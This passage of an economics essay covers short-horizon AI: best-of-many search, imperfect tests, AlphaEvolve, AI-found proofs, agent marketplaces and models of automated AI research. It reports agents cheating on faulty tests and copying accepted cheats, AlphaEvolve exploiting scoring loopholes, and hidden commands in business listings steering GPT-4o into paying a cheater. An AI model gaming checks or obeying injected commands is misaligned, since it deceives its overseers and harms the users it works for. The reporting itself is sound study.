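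Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing agents between tasks removed most of the difference. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and two after a second.

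The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. Vaid also designed the experiments to tempt the agents. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in an ordinary project. They do show that when agents share their work, a supervisor can't treat their mistakes as independent.

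Vaid's reviewer could recognise a cheat as soon as it saw the code, because the rule was explicit. But a poor decision whose effects take a long time to show may not break any rule. If one of the pump company's agents chose an alarm setting that woke too few patients and a reviewer accepted it, other agents could copy the setting into several new pump models before the first complaints arrived.

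## Replacing judgment with many cheap trials

A firm that can't tell in advance which option is best can sometimes try many and keep the one that works best. Suppose the pump company wants a tube that blocks less often. An engineer with 20 years' experience might pick a good shape at once. Short-horizon AI could instead generate 1,000 shapes, simulate the flow of insulin through each and keep the best. The company would no longer need the engineer's judgment for this choice, provided the simulation predicts which tubes will block in use.

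### The best of many candidates

Suppose the candidates' values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a perfect test identifies the best one. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. If the engineer's designs are typically two standard deviations better than the AI's average, the engineer would usually beat the best of 10 but lose to the best of 100. The returns diminish quickly, so the best of a million is only 4.9 above the mean.

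Trying many candidates helps more when a few are worth far more than the rest. Suppose that each time the required value doubles, only a quarter as many candidates reach it. The value of the best one then grows with the square root of the number tried, so trying 100 times as many makes the best one worth ten times as much.

Searching in rounds can achieve even more. If the AI tests 100 designs, then tests 100 variations on the winner, and so on for ten rounds, it could in principle gain 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 from testing 1,000 designs at once. Real gains shrink as designs approach physical limits. Each round also has to wait for the one before it, so ten rounds take ten hours if each test takes an hour, but 30 years if each test is a three-year clinical trial.

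### Imperfect and early tests

Most tests are imperfect. If ρ is the correlation between test scores and true value, and both follow normal distributions, the top-scoring candidate's expected advantage is

ρ × the expected advantage with a perfect test

| Candidates | Perfect test | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
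| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual quality, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is only about one standard deviation better than average. The top scorer among a million is no better than the top scorer among ten on a perfect test. Starting from 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 helps more than testing a thousand times as many.

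Trying many options and keeping the best works less well when outcomes are delayed, because early results often predict final ones poorly. Suppose a product's success after three years is the sum of 36 independent, equally important monthly surprises. The first month's result then has a correlation of only 0.17 with the final one, and the total after nine months has a correlation of 0.5. If a firm launched 1,000 such products and kept the best performer after one month, that product's expected final success would be only about half a standard deviation above the average. Early results predict better when a product has some fixed quality that affects sales from the start.

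Drug research shows what can happen when candidates become cheap to make but tests remain poor at predicting results in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In their model of drug discovery, raising a test's correlation with results in patients by 0.1 often improves decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is very low, even screening thousands of times as many candidates makes little difference. Adding a second test can make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first and predicts the final outcome poorly.

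Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the tests in use have become worse on average because researchers found good treatments for the diseases with good tests, which left the diseases with poor ones. Competition from good existing drugs probably raised costs too. If the hypothesis is right, something similar could happen across an economy with short-horizon AI. Firms would quickly solve the problems that have good tests, and the remaining problems would become the weak links.

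Some of the error in a test is random noise, which AI can reduce by repeating the test and averaging the results. In *A high-throughput screen to identify novel synthetic lethal compounds*, two runs of the same test on the same chemicals had an average correlation of 0.42. But repetition doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised trials in people.

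### Searching for better programs

Search works best where a computer can score each candidate accurately and quickly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system built for such problems. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores solutions. Language models propose changes, computers run and score each new version, and the system builds on the good ones. The researchers got worse results when they made the models start from the original program every time.

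| Problem | How AlphaEvolve scored candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers | Counting the multiplications in an exact method | 48, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49 |
| Assigning jobs to Google's computers | Simulating past workloads | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A routine used to train Google's Gemini models | Timing it on the chips | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |

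Engineers would have needed months to tune the Gemini routine by hand. AlphaEvolve finished in days because each version took little time to run and score. The third row also shows a weak-link effect. A 23% speedup cut training time by only 1%, presumably because the routine accounts for about 5% of that time.

Later results cover more industries. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing computer memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. A logistics company used it to improve its delivery routes by 10.4%. Google DeepMind chose these examples, so they don't show how often the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so other developers can reproduce much of its success. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers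 in July 2026, but customers still supply the starting algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026).

Those goals can take a long time to define. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. By contrast, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each of the 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Finding a scoring program that rewards the right thing may take much longer than writing one.

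Expert advice also remained valuable. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve kept finding mediocre constructions until they told it that a much better one was possible. Its results then improved immediately and eventually matched that construction. They found the system strong at combining standard ideas but weak on problems that needed a deep new insight. It also did best when scores could rise gradually, because it could build on small improvements.

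### Proofs and very large programs

A proof is usually either right or wrong, so there may be no gradual score to improve. Newer models have still found deep proofs, which computers can check quickly. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how an internal Claude model found a counterexample on 14 November 2026. Anthropic published it on 2 December in a five-page paper, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

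Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof and passed it through three separate checkers within four days. Feedback on human proofs of the opposite answer was much slower or less certain. Two mathematicians announced one in 2013 and withdrew it after others found a gap. Another mathematician posted one in 2023, and three years later the field had not accepted it.

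Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so someone has to compare the two. Go Check Yourself did this by tracing the definitions, and the statement matched. Reading one statement is far less work than reading a whole proof. Anthropic describes a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude began in August 2026 and that is about 13 million lines long. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, reading it carefully would take roughly three to five working years.

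Some results are easy to check even without Lean. In July 2026 a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample was 216 characters long. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years, but anyone with algebra software could check it. A long proof in ordinary prose takes much more effort to check because experts have to work through it line by line. Quanta Magazine reports that one geometer called a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude "so poorly written". Google Research's *AI as a research partner* points out that mathematics found by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it.

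The very large software projects that Redwood Research tried also have quick feedback. Each would have taken people 3 to 30 person-years, but the AI could rerun its tests after every change. The researcher spent only an hour or two writing the initial guidance. AI was especially good at reproducing existing programs, where almost any test result can be checked against the original.

Redwood Research divides tasks into those the AI can check as it works, those only its developers can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. AI's performance seems to drop much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. A test that exists only in the developer's training system can improve the next model, but the current model can't use it to correct a mistake halfway through a project.

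In smaller research projects, the same researcher partly made up for the AI's poor judgment by having it do much more low-value work. This didn't succeed on a program that experts had already optimised heavily, where the AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments because it was bad at finding new ideas and choosing among them.

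### How businesses already experiment

Online companies have replaced some managers' judgment with *A/B tests*, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a small change to the headlines of adverts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. At Google and Bing, only about 10–20% of experiments have positive results, so even experienced staff can't reliably predict which ideas will work.

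Quick results can also mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made Bing's search results much worse. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A company that judged success by those figures would have kept the bug and probably lost users later.

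Venture capital firms run slower trials. They invest in many young companies, expect most to disappoint and give more money to those that do well. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compared the scores that partners at a large venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the companies' eventual performance. The correlation was about 0.1. With a correlation that low, the top scorer among 1,000 companies would be expected to perform only 0.3 standard deviations better than average. The data cover only companies the firm funded, so the partners may have been much better at rejecting hopeless ones.

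An AI that learned to imitate those partners would make similarly weak predictions. Venture firms can still make money because a few huge successes pay for the failures, and search is well suited to payoffs this uneven.

Start-ups can also test parts of their own business. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) followed about 35,000 start-ups and found that those that adopted A/B testing performed 30–100% better after a year. The study measured performance mainly by website visits, which are themselves an early signal. The start-ups chose whether to test, so some of the difference may reflect better management. Even a doubling would be a one-time gain for each firm, unless testing also helped it keep improving faster.

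### Where search fails

Some trials take too many resources to run in large numbers. If the pump company needed 300 patients to test each design, testing 1,000 designs would take 300,000 patients, and the results would still take three years. The company can first rule out some designs with simulations and bench tests, but it may then discard the best design because it scored badly on an early test.

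Other decisions allow only one attempt. The company can't sell itself to 1,000 buyers and keep the best outcome. A trial can also change what it measures. Patients may leave if they discover that others pay less for the same pump, a competitor may copy a product during its test launch, and employees who have been through five experimental reorganisations may respond badly to a sixth, even if it is sensible.

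Search also requires a way to score each trial, and people often disagree about what they want or recognise it only when they see it. The pump company could count how often patients silence an alarm, but a low count might mean either that the alarm is useful or that patients can't hear it.

A larger search is also more likely to find flaws in the test. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes instead of solving the problem. In some cases, the scoring program checked a condition only at certain points, and a candidate met it at those points but not between them. If one candidate in 1,000 gets a perfect score through a loophole but is worthless in practice, the chance that at least one such candidate appears is 1% in a search of 10, 63% in a search of 1,000 and almost 100% in a search of 10,000. Without a second, different test, the largest search is the most likely to select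 a worthless candidate.

### Which strategic decisions firms can test

Firms can turn some strategic decisions into trials by making a small, reversible version of the change. The table gives examples for the pump company.

| Decision | Possible trial | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How much to charge for supplies | Different prices in different regions for three months | Whether patients will switch brands when they next replace a pump |
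| Whether to merge customer support with engineering | Merge the teams for one product | Whether later pumps will be better |
| Whom to hire as head of engineering | A paid project lasting a few weeks | How well the person will lead over several years |
| Which pump to develop | Simulations, prototypes and a small patient study | Long-term safety and sales |
| Whether to buy a rival | None that resembles the purchase | Almost everything that matters |

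Cheap AI makes these trials more attractive because it can build the prototypes, prepare the variations and analyse the results. The first three trials would need little more than the firm's usual customers, staff and candidates. But a trial can replace judgment only if its early result predicts the later one, and a firm can learn how well it predicts only from past cases whose later results are known.

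Checking whether an early signal predicts success takes more cases than most firms have. Suppose the signal's true correlation with success is 0.3. With ten past products, the standard error of the measured correlation is also about 0.3, so the firm couldn't tell a useful signal from a worthless one. With 100 products, the error falls to about 0.09. An online shop can complete 100 experiments in a few months, while a company that launches a new pump every three years would need 300 years. The pump company could learn sooner if other manufacturers were willing to pool their records with it.

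## Cheaper coordination between people and firms

To pool their records, pump makers would have to find willing partners, agree on what to share and check that nobody was leaving out failures. Economists call the costs of arranging such deals *transaction costs*. Much of the work is reading, writing and talking, which AI does cheaply. If coordination costs limit how finely people divide their work, short-horizon AI might let them divide it further.

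### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist when markets can coordinate production through prices. Inside a company, workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not because the other department pays more. Coase answered that using a market is costly, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. They may also need someone's help for years without yet knowing what they will want done. An employment contract leaves those details open, and the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits.

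The pump company can order 10,000 batteries from a supplier because it can specify them today. It employs engineers partly because it can't say what it will need from them in two years. But managing people also has costs, and managers may make more mistakes as they direct more activities. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market.

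In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson explained when dealings between firms are most likely to go wrong. He argues that all complex contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything. These gaps matter little if both sides can easily find another partner, but much more when one side has made an investment that loses its value outside the deal, which Williamson calls *asset specificity*.

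Suppose a supplier spends $5 million on equipment for a sensor that fits only this company's pumps. If a regulator then demands a new design, the supplier can hold out for a high price, and the company can threaten to abandon the equipment. If one firm owned both businesses, one boss could settle the dispute. Researchers had published more than 800 tests of this theory by 2006, and Williamson reports that they broadly supported it.

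### Quick and slow steps in a deal

Buying the sensor involves five kinds of coordination work, and each has both quick and slow results.

| Step | What the company can learn within days | What it may learn only years later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Which suppliers make suitable sensors | Whether the supplier stays in business |
| Describing what it wants | Whether a sample meets the specification | Whether the specification suits patients |
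| Bargaining | The price and delivery date | Whether the terms still work after a change in design |
| Monitoring | Whether shipments arrive on time and pass tests | Whether the supplier cut corners that shorten the sensor's life |
| Settling disputes | Whether a late delivery broke the contract | Who caused a fault that took three years to appear |

Short-horizon AI could do most of the work in the middle column. That column includes nearly all the work of buying batteries, but the expensive problems with the custom sensor are mostly in the right-hand column. AI would therefore lower costs most for purchases that markets already handle fairly well.

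### The Coasean singularity

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI agents could cut transaction costs dramatically and shift the boundary between firms and markets. An agent could request quotes from hundreds of suppliers at once. Because it costs little to run, it could also keep many negotiations open for months. For example, it could start bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027. People would also attempt deals that were previously too much trouble.

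An agent can represent someone well only if it knows what they want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. They expect agents to spread more easily where preferences are simple.

Agents might also make better kinds of market practical, such as *deferred acceptance*, a method David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each jobseeker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody has another application to make. At the end, no jobseeker and employer who weren't matched would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

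The method requires everyone to rank their options, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An AI agent might infer a ranking from a paragraph about a person's tastes. But a ranking of employers is a prediction about what working for them will be like, and the method can't correct a prediction that turns out wrong two years later.

Cheap agents would create problems too. They could flood employers and sellers with messages. Firms could respond to careful AI shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to eliminate them. One person could also run thousands of agents that pose as different people, so markets may need digital identity documents or even iris scans.

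Developers have solved some of this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but finds none for deciding who gets something that many agents want.

### Experiments with trading agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI shoppers dealt with AI-run restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The shopper's score for a purchase was

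value × fit − price

where value was twice the average price of the order, and fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the average price was $15, a suitable meal for $14 scored 16. The same meal without the live music scored −14, so a careless purchase was worse than none.

When the system gave shoppers the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. With a more realistic search tool, leading models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest suitable menu without checking amenities.

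When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, so a business gains more from replying quickly than from having a better or cheaper product.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat, for instance by inventing awards or hiding commands to the AI shopper in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the cheating business. Newer models may compare offers more carefully. The simulation was easy in one important way, because a shopper could learn what it was buying just by asking.

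In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, though one bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already had. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

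Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

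The buyer paid the extra $27 for the bicycle. If everyone buys a better agent to bargain harder, they may spend more on computing and end up with much the same prices. The stronger model may also have created some value, since its users completed about two more deals each.

Bargaining agents can harm the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent trained to bargain closed deals at an average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people in the same trading games and found that both achieved similar total gains. This suggests that agents would save people time but wouldn't find much better trades.

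Agents look weakest where buyers can't judge what they are getting. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where expert sellers know more than their customers, as car mechanics do. In some versions, AI customers kept going to the experts even when they would have earned more by staying away.

### When everyone can send more messages

When AI speeds up only the writing of job adverts, employers may post more of them without hiring more people. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton offered randomly chosen employers on an online job site an AI-written first draft of their advert. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they did not make more hires. The extra adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and these adverts wasted applicants' time.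 If the 44% saving applies to each advert, employers' total writing time fell by about a third, while jobseekers had 19% more adverts to consider.

Before AI, a detailed job advert suggested that the employer was serious. MIT Sloan reports that AI-drafted adverts were all about the same length, and that the ones employers spent least time on attracted more applicants. Emma Wiles, who co-wrote the study, suggests that making employers pay a small fee, such as ten cents or a dollar, might be one way to address this.

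Applicants can use AI to write too. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews.

In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, those who received algorithmic writing help with their resumes were 8% more likely to get hired (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025, *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*). Clearer writing may help employers spot good candidates. But some of the gain could have come at the expense of applicants without help, so the result doesn't show that total hiring would rise by 8% if everyone had it.

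### Meetings, reports and knowledge inside firms

Coordination takes up a large part of office work. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 chief executives for *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018) and found that the executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings. Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work?* (2023) found that communication took up 57% of the time people spent in the company's office programs. That figure excludes work done outside those programs, so communication probably takes up a smaller share of the whole working day.

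AI has so far reduced time spent on email more than time spent in meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, 2025) studied several thousand office workers, a random half of whom received an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent about three hours less on email each week, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. A worker can answer email faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to change their habits.

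Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week. If workers spent all of it on equally productive work, output would rise by about 8%. Suppose instead that communication takes half of all working time and AI halves the communication needed for each unit of output. Output would then rise by a third, or double if AI removed the need for communication. A finer division of labour could add to these gains, but without it they are one-time increases far below a tenfold rise.

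AI can also spread knowledge without a meeting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer-support system trained on past conversations, and found that it helped new agents most. During outages, agents who had used the system still did better than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it.

### Conflicts, trust and responsibility

Many meetings are long because people want different things. If the pump company's sales team wants to launch in March and its engineers want six more months of testing, AI can summarise both arguments in a minute, but someone still has to choose, and the losing side has to accept the choice. Faster messages could even prolong the argument if each side's agent keeps producing new reasons.

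Trust usually takes time to build because it depends on how people behave when they could gain by cheating. AI could help by collecting evidence from earlier customers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) shows in theory that what one buyer's agent learns can help later buyers, but only if the platform observes and shares it. If a sensor fails after three years, even perfect sharing would provide no evidence of the failure until then.

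Shahidi and colleagues describe an unsettled dispute over whether the person who delegated a decision or the company that built the agent should pay when the agent makes a bad deal. A 2024 European Union directive extended product liability to software, which covers part of the problem. Until the rules are clear, firms will probably want a person to approve large purchases, which will limit those purchases to the number that person has time to review.

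### Whether firms would grow or shrink

Coase saw that the telephone could make firms larger by helping managers direct distant offices, or smaller by helping buyers deal with distant suppliers. Suppose coordinating a batch of packaging costs the pump company $100 in-house and $120 with a supplier. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $80 and the supplier cost to $60, the company should buy its packaging. If AI instead cuts them to $50 and $96, the company should keep making its packaging and may take on other work too.

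Williamson's theory gives another reason why firms don't grow indefinitely. A large firm could buy a small one, leave it alone and step in only when that would help. But the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits away from the small firm's managers, and the managers may neglect equipment they no longer own. AI could audit the accounts quickly, but neglect may take years to show and be hard to prove.

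Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) that average firm size fell after industries invested in information technology, with the largest declines two to three years later. This correlation doesn't establish that the technology made firms smaller, and AI may have a different effect because large firms can more easily afford the fixed cost of adapting it to their work. Headcount could also be a poor measure of firm size, since a firm that replaces half its staff with AI may be coordinating more activity than before.

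For the pump company, the balance probably depends on the kind of work. It might buy more of its batteries, packaging and bookkeeping from outside, because agents can compare suppliers and check the results within days. It would have much less reason to outsource the custom sensor, because it could take years to discover that a partner was bad, and by then the partner would be hard to replace.

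## Automating short tasks in research

Cheaper batteries and bookkeeping would lower the pump company's costs once, but faster research could raise economic growth for much longer. Short-horizon AI may speed up AI research more than any other kind.

### Cotra's 2022 argument

In 2022, Cotra's main reason for expecting transformative AI sooner was that AI might only have to automate most AI research first. If people would need ten years to work out how to build an AI scientist, coding models that made the whole field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

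AI research suits short-horizon AI in several ways. A developer can change how a small model learns and often see within hours whether it makes fewer mistakes. Coding models could therefore try huge numbers of small changes to a model's structure, its training procedure and the measure of error it learns to reduce. They would also have plenty of examples to learn from, including public code, companies' private code and recordings of programmers' keystrokes. Cotra pointed out that a program shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work. These models would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra thought that ability might need long-horizon training, but researchers could develop it later, once the field was moving faster.

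One reader objected that such a search may find only small tweaks. The easy improvements might soon run out, and an AI scientist might need a completely new way of learning. Nobody can list all the possible learning methods and test each one. Another reader doubted that human labour was holding AI research back. Recent record scores on two well-known tests had come from fairly simple techniques and enormous amounts of computing, and replacing the researchers would not make the computers any faster.

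AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time looks like the kind of tweak the first reader had in mind. Newer models have since found deep mathematical proofs, so AI can now do much more than make small adjustments, at least where a computer can check the answer. A new learning method is harder to check because it may work in a small model and fail in a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. Researchers can sometimes predict the result from much smaller models, but nobody knows how far beyond those models the predictions will hold. The feedback horizon in AI research therefore ranges from hours to several months.

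### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model, the source of the formula that converts time horizons into an automated share, asks when faster AI research would sustain itself. It holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed, so any lasting acceleration must come from better software. AI technology, A, improves at the rate

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

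where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

AI can raise R through better *capability*, which lets it do a larger share of research tasks, and through better *efficiency*, which lets each unit of computing do more work on the tasks AI can already do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. If only capability improves, the same chips cover more kinds of task, and the laboratory's output never exceeds that of 2,000 researchers. If only efficiency improves, the chips might do the work of a million people, but the tasks that AI can't do still impose the usual ceiling. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, that ceiling is 366 times what the researchers could achieve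 alone.

Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its *return*. The efficiency return is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles once. The capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles. Both have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If doubling cumulative research less than doubles the capacity to do more research, the next doubling takes longer than the last. Eventually the lower return determines how fast progress goes.

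| Lower return | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | about 3 weeks |

Tadepalli estimates the returns from recent growth rates:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

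capability return = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here k again describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and s is the share of the growth in time horizons that comes from better software instead of more computing. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86 and give an efficiency return of 1.07. The time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, a rate of 1.93. With k at 1.31, s at 0.46 and σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raised the ceiling 11-fold.

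Both returns exceed 1, but the return for efficiency is only slightly above it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of them, which counts in the model as a software intelligence explosion. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are poor and mostly describe the past.

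An explosion in this sense can also be very slow. At a return of 1.07, AI progress would become ten times faster only after cumulative research had doubled about 47 times. By then AI would have to be more than a quadrillion times as efficient as it is now, and physical limits would probably stop the process long before that. Cases with a return well above 1 matter most for the economy.

Estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely. One method tracks how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen. After adjusting for better hardware, this gives an improvement of 3.2-fold a year and a return of about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained older kinds of model with and without particular inventions. Of the improvement they could explain between 2012 and 2023, almost all came from inventions that help more as models get larger. The rest amounts to about 9%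 a year, for a return of 0.1. That figure probably understates efficiency growth for the largest models, but the gap between the estimates shows how uncertain the true rate is. Tadepalli finds that learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The capability return is less safely above the threshold than it looks, because it depends on k, which METR's short, tidy test tasks probably overstate. Lowering k to 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, reduces the return to about 1.4. The value of 0.34 implied by GDPval's office tasks would reduce it to 0.9, below the threshold, though few of those tasks resemble AI research. The formula also doesn't account for short decisions whose results take a year to judge.

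Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers, not the computing they would need for experiments. A shortage of computing for experiments could stop an explosion even if both returns were high.

### If the automated share stops rising

If AI never learns the research tasks with long feedback horizons, the automated share stays fixed, the ceiling stops rising and the capability return is zero. Efficiency can keep improving, but research output levels off just below the ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Permanently short-horizon AI therefore can't cause an explosion in this model, however efficient it becomes.

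Automating short tasks could still bring AI progress forward by several years. Research staff has been growing fast enough to multiply research effort tenfold every 2.7 years. If AI made all researchers permanently ten times as productive and hiring continued at the same rate, the field would eventually be 2.7 years ahead of where it would have been, and would then advance at its old pace. A 366-fold gain would put it about seven years ahead. This is a level effect like the ones in the wider economy, except that it brings forward better AI.

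Several extra years of progress may be enough for Cotra's argument. Short-horizon coding models don't have to sustain an explosion themselves if that progress leads to ways of automating the remaining tasks. The automated share of tasks would then start rising again, and the explosion could follow. But if the remaining tasks are hard because each attempt takes years to judge, the extra progress might make little difference to them.

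### Experiments and research judgment

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, they could test many more ideas with a fixed supply of chips.

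Much also depends on how far extra thought can replace experiments. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, Epoch AI argues, an explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. The formula that Jones and Tonetti used for infinite software helps explain why. If labour accounts for half the value of research and the elasticity is 0.7, unlimited labour raises research output only about fivefold. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

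Most optimistic calculations assume that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates that put the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues treat AI as one sector of an economy in which advances in one field help others. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Better chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. But chip factories take years to build, so this route would be slower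 than improving software, and it too depends on a rising share of tasks being automated.

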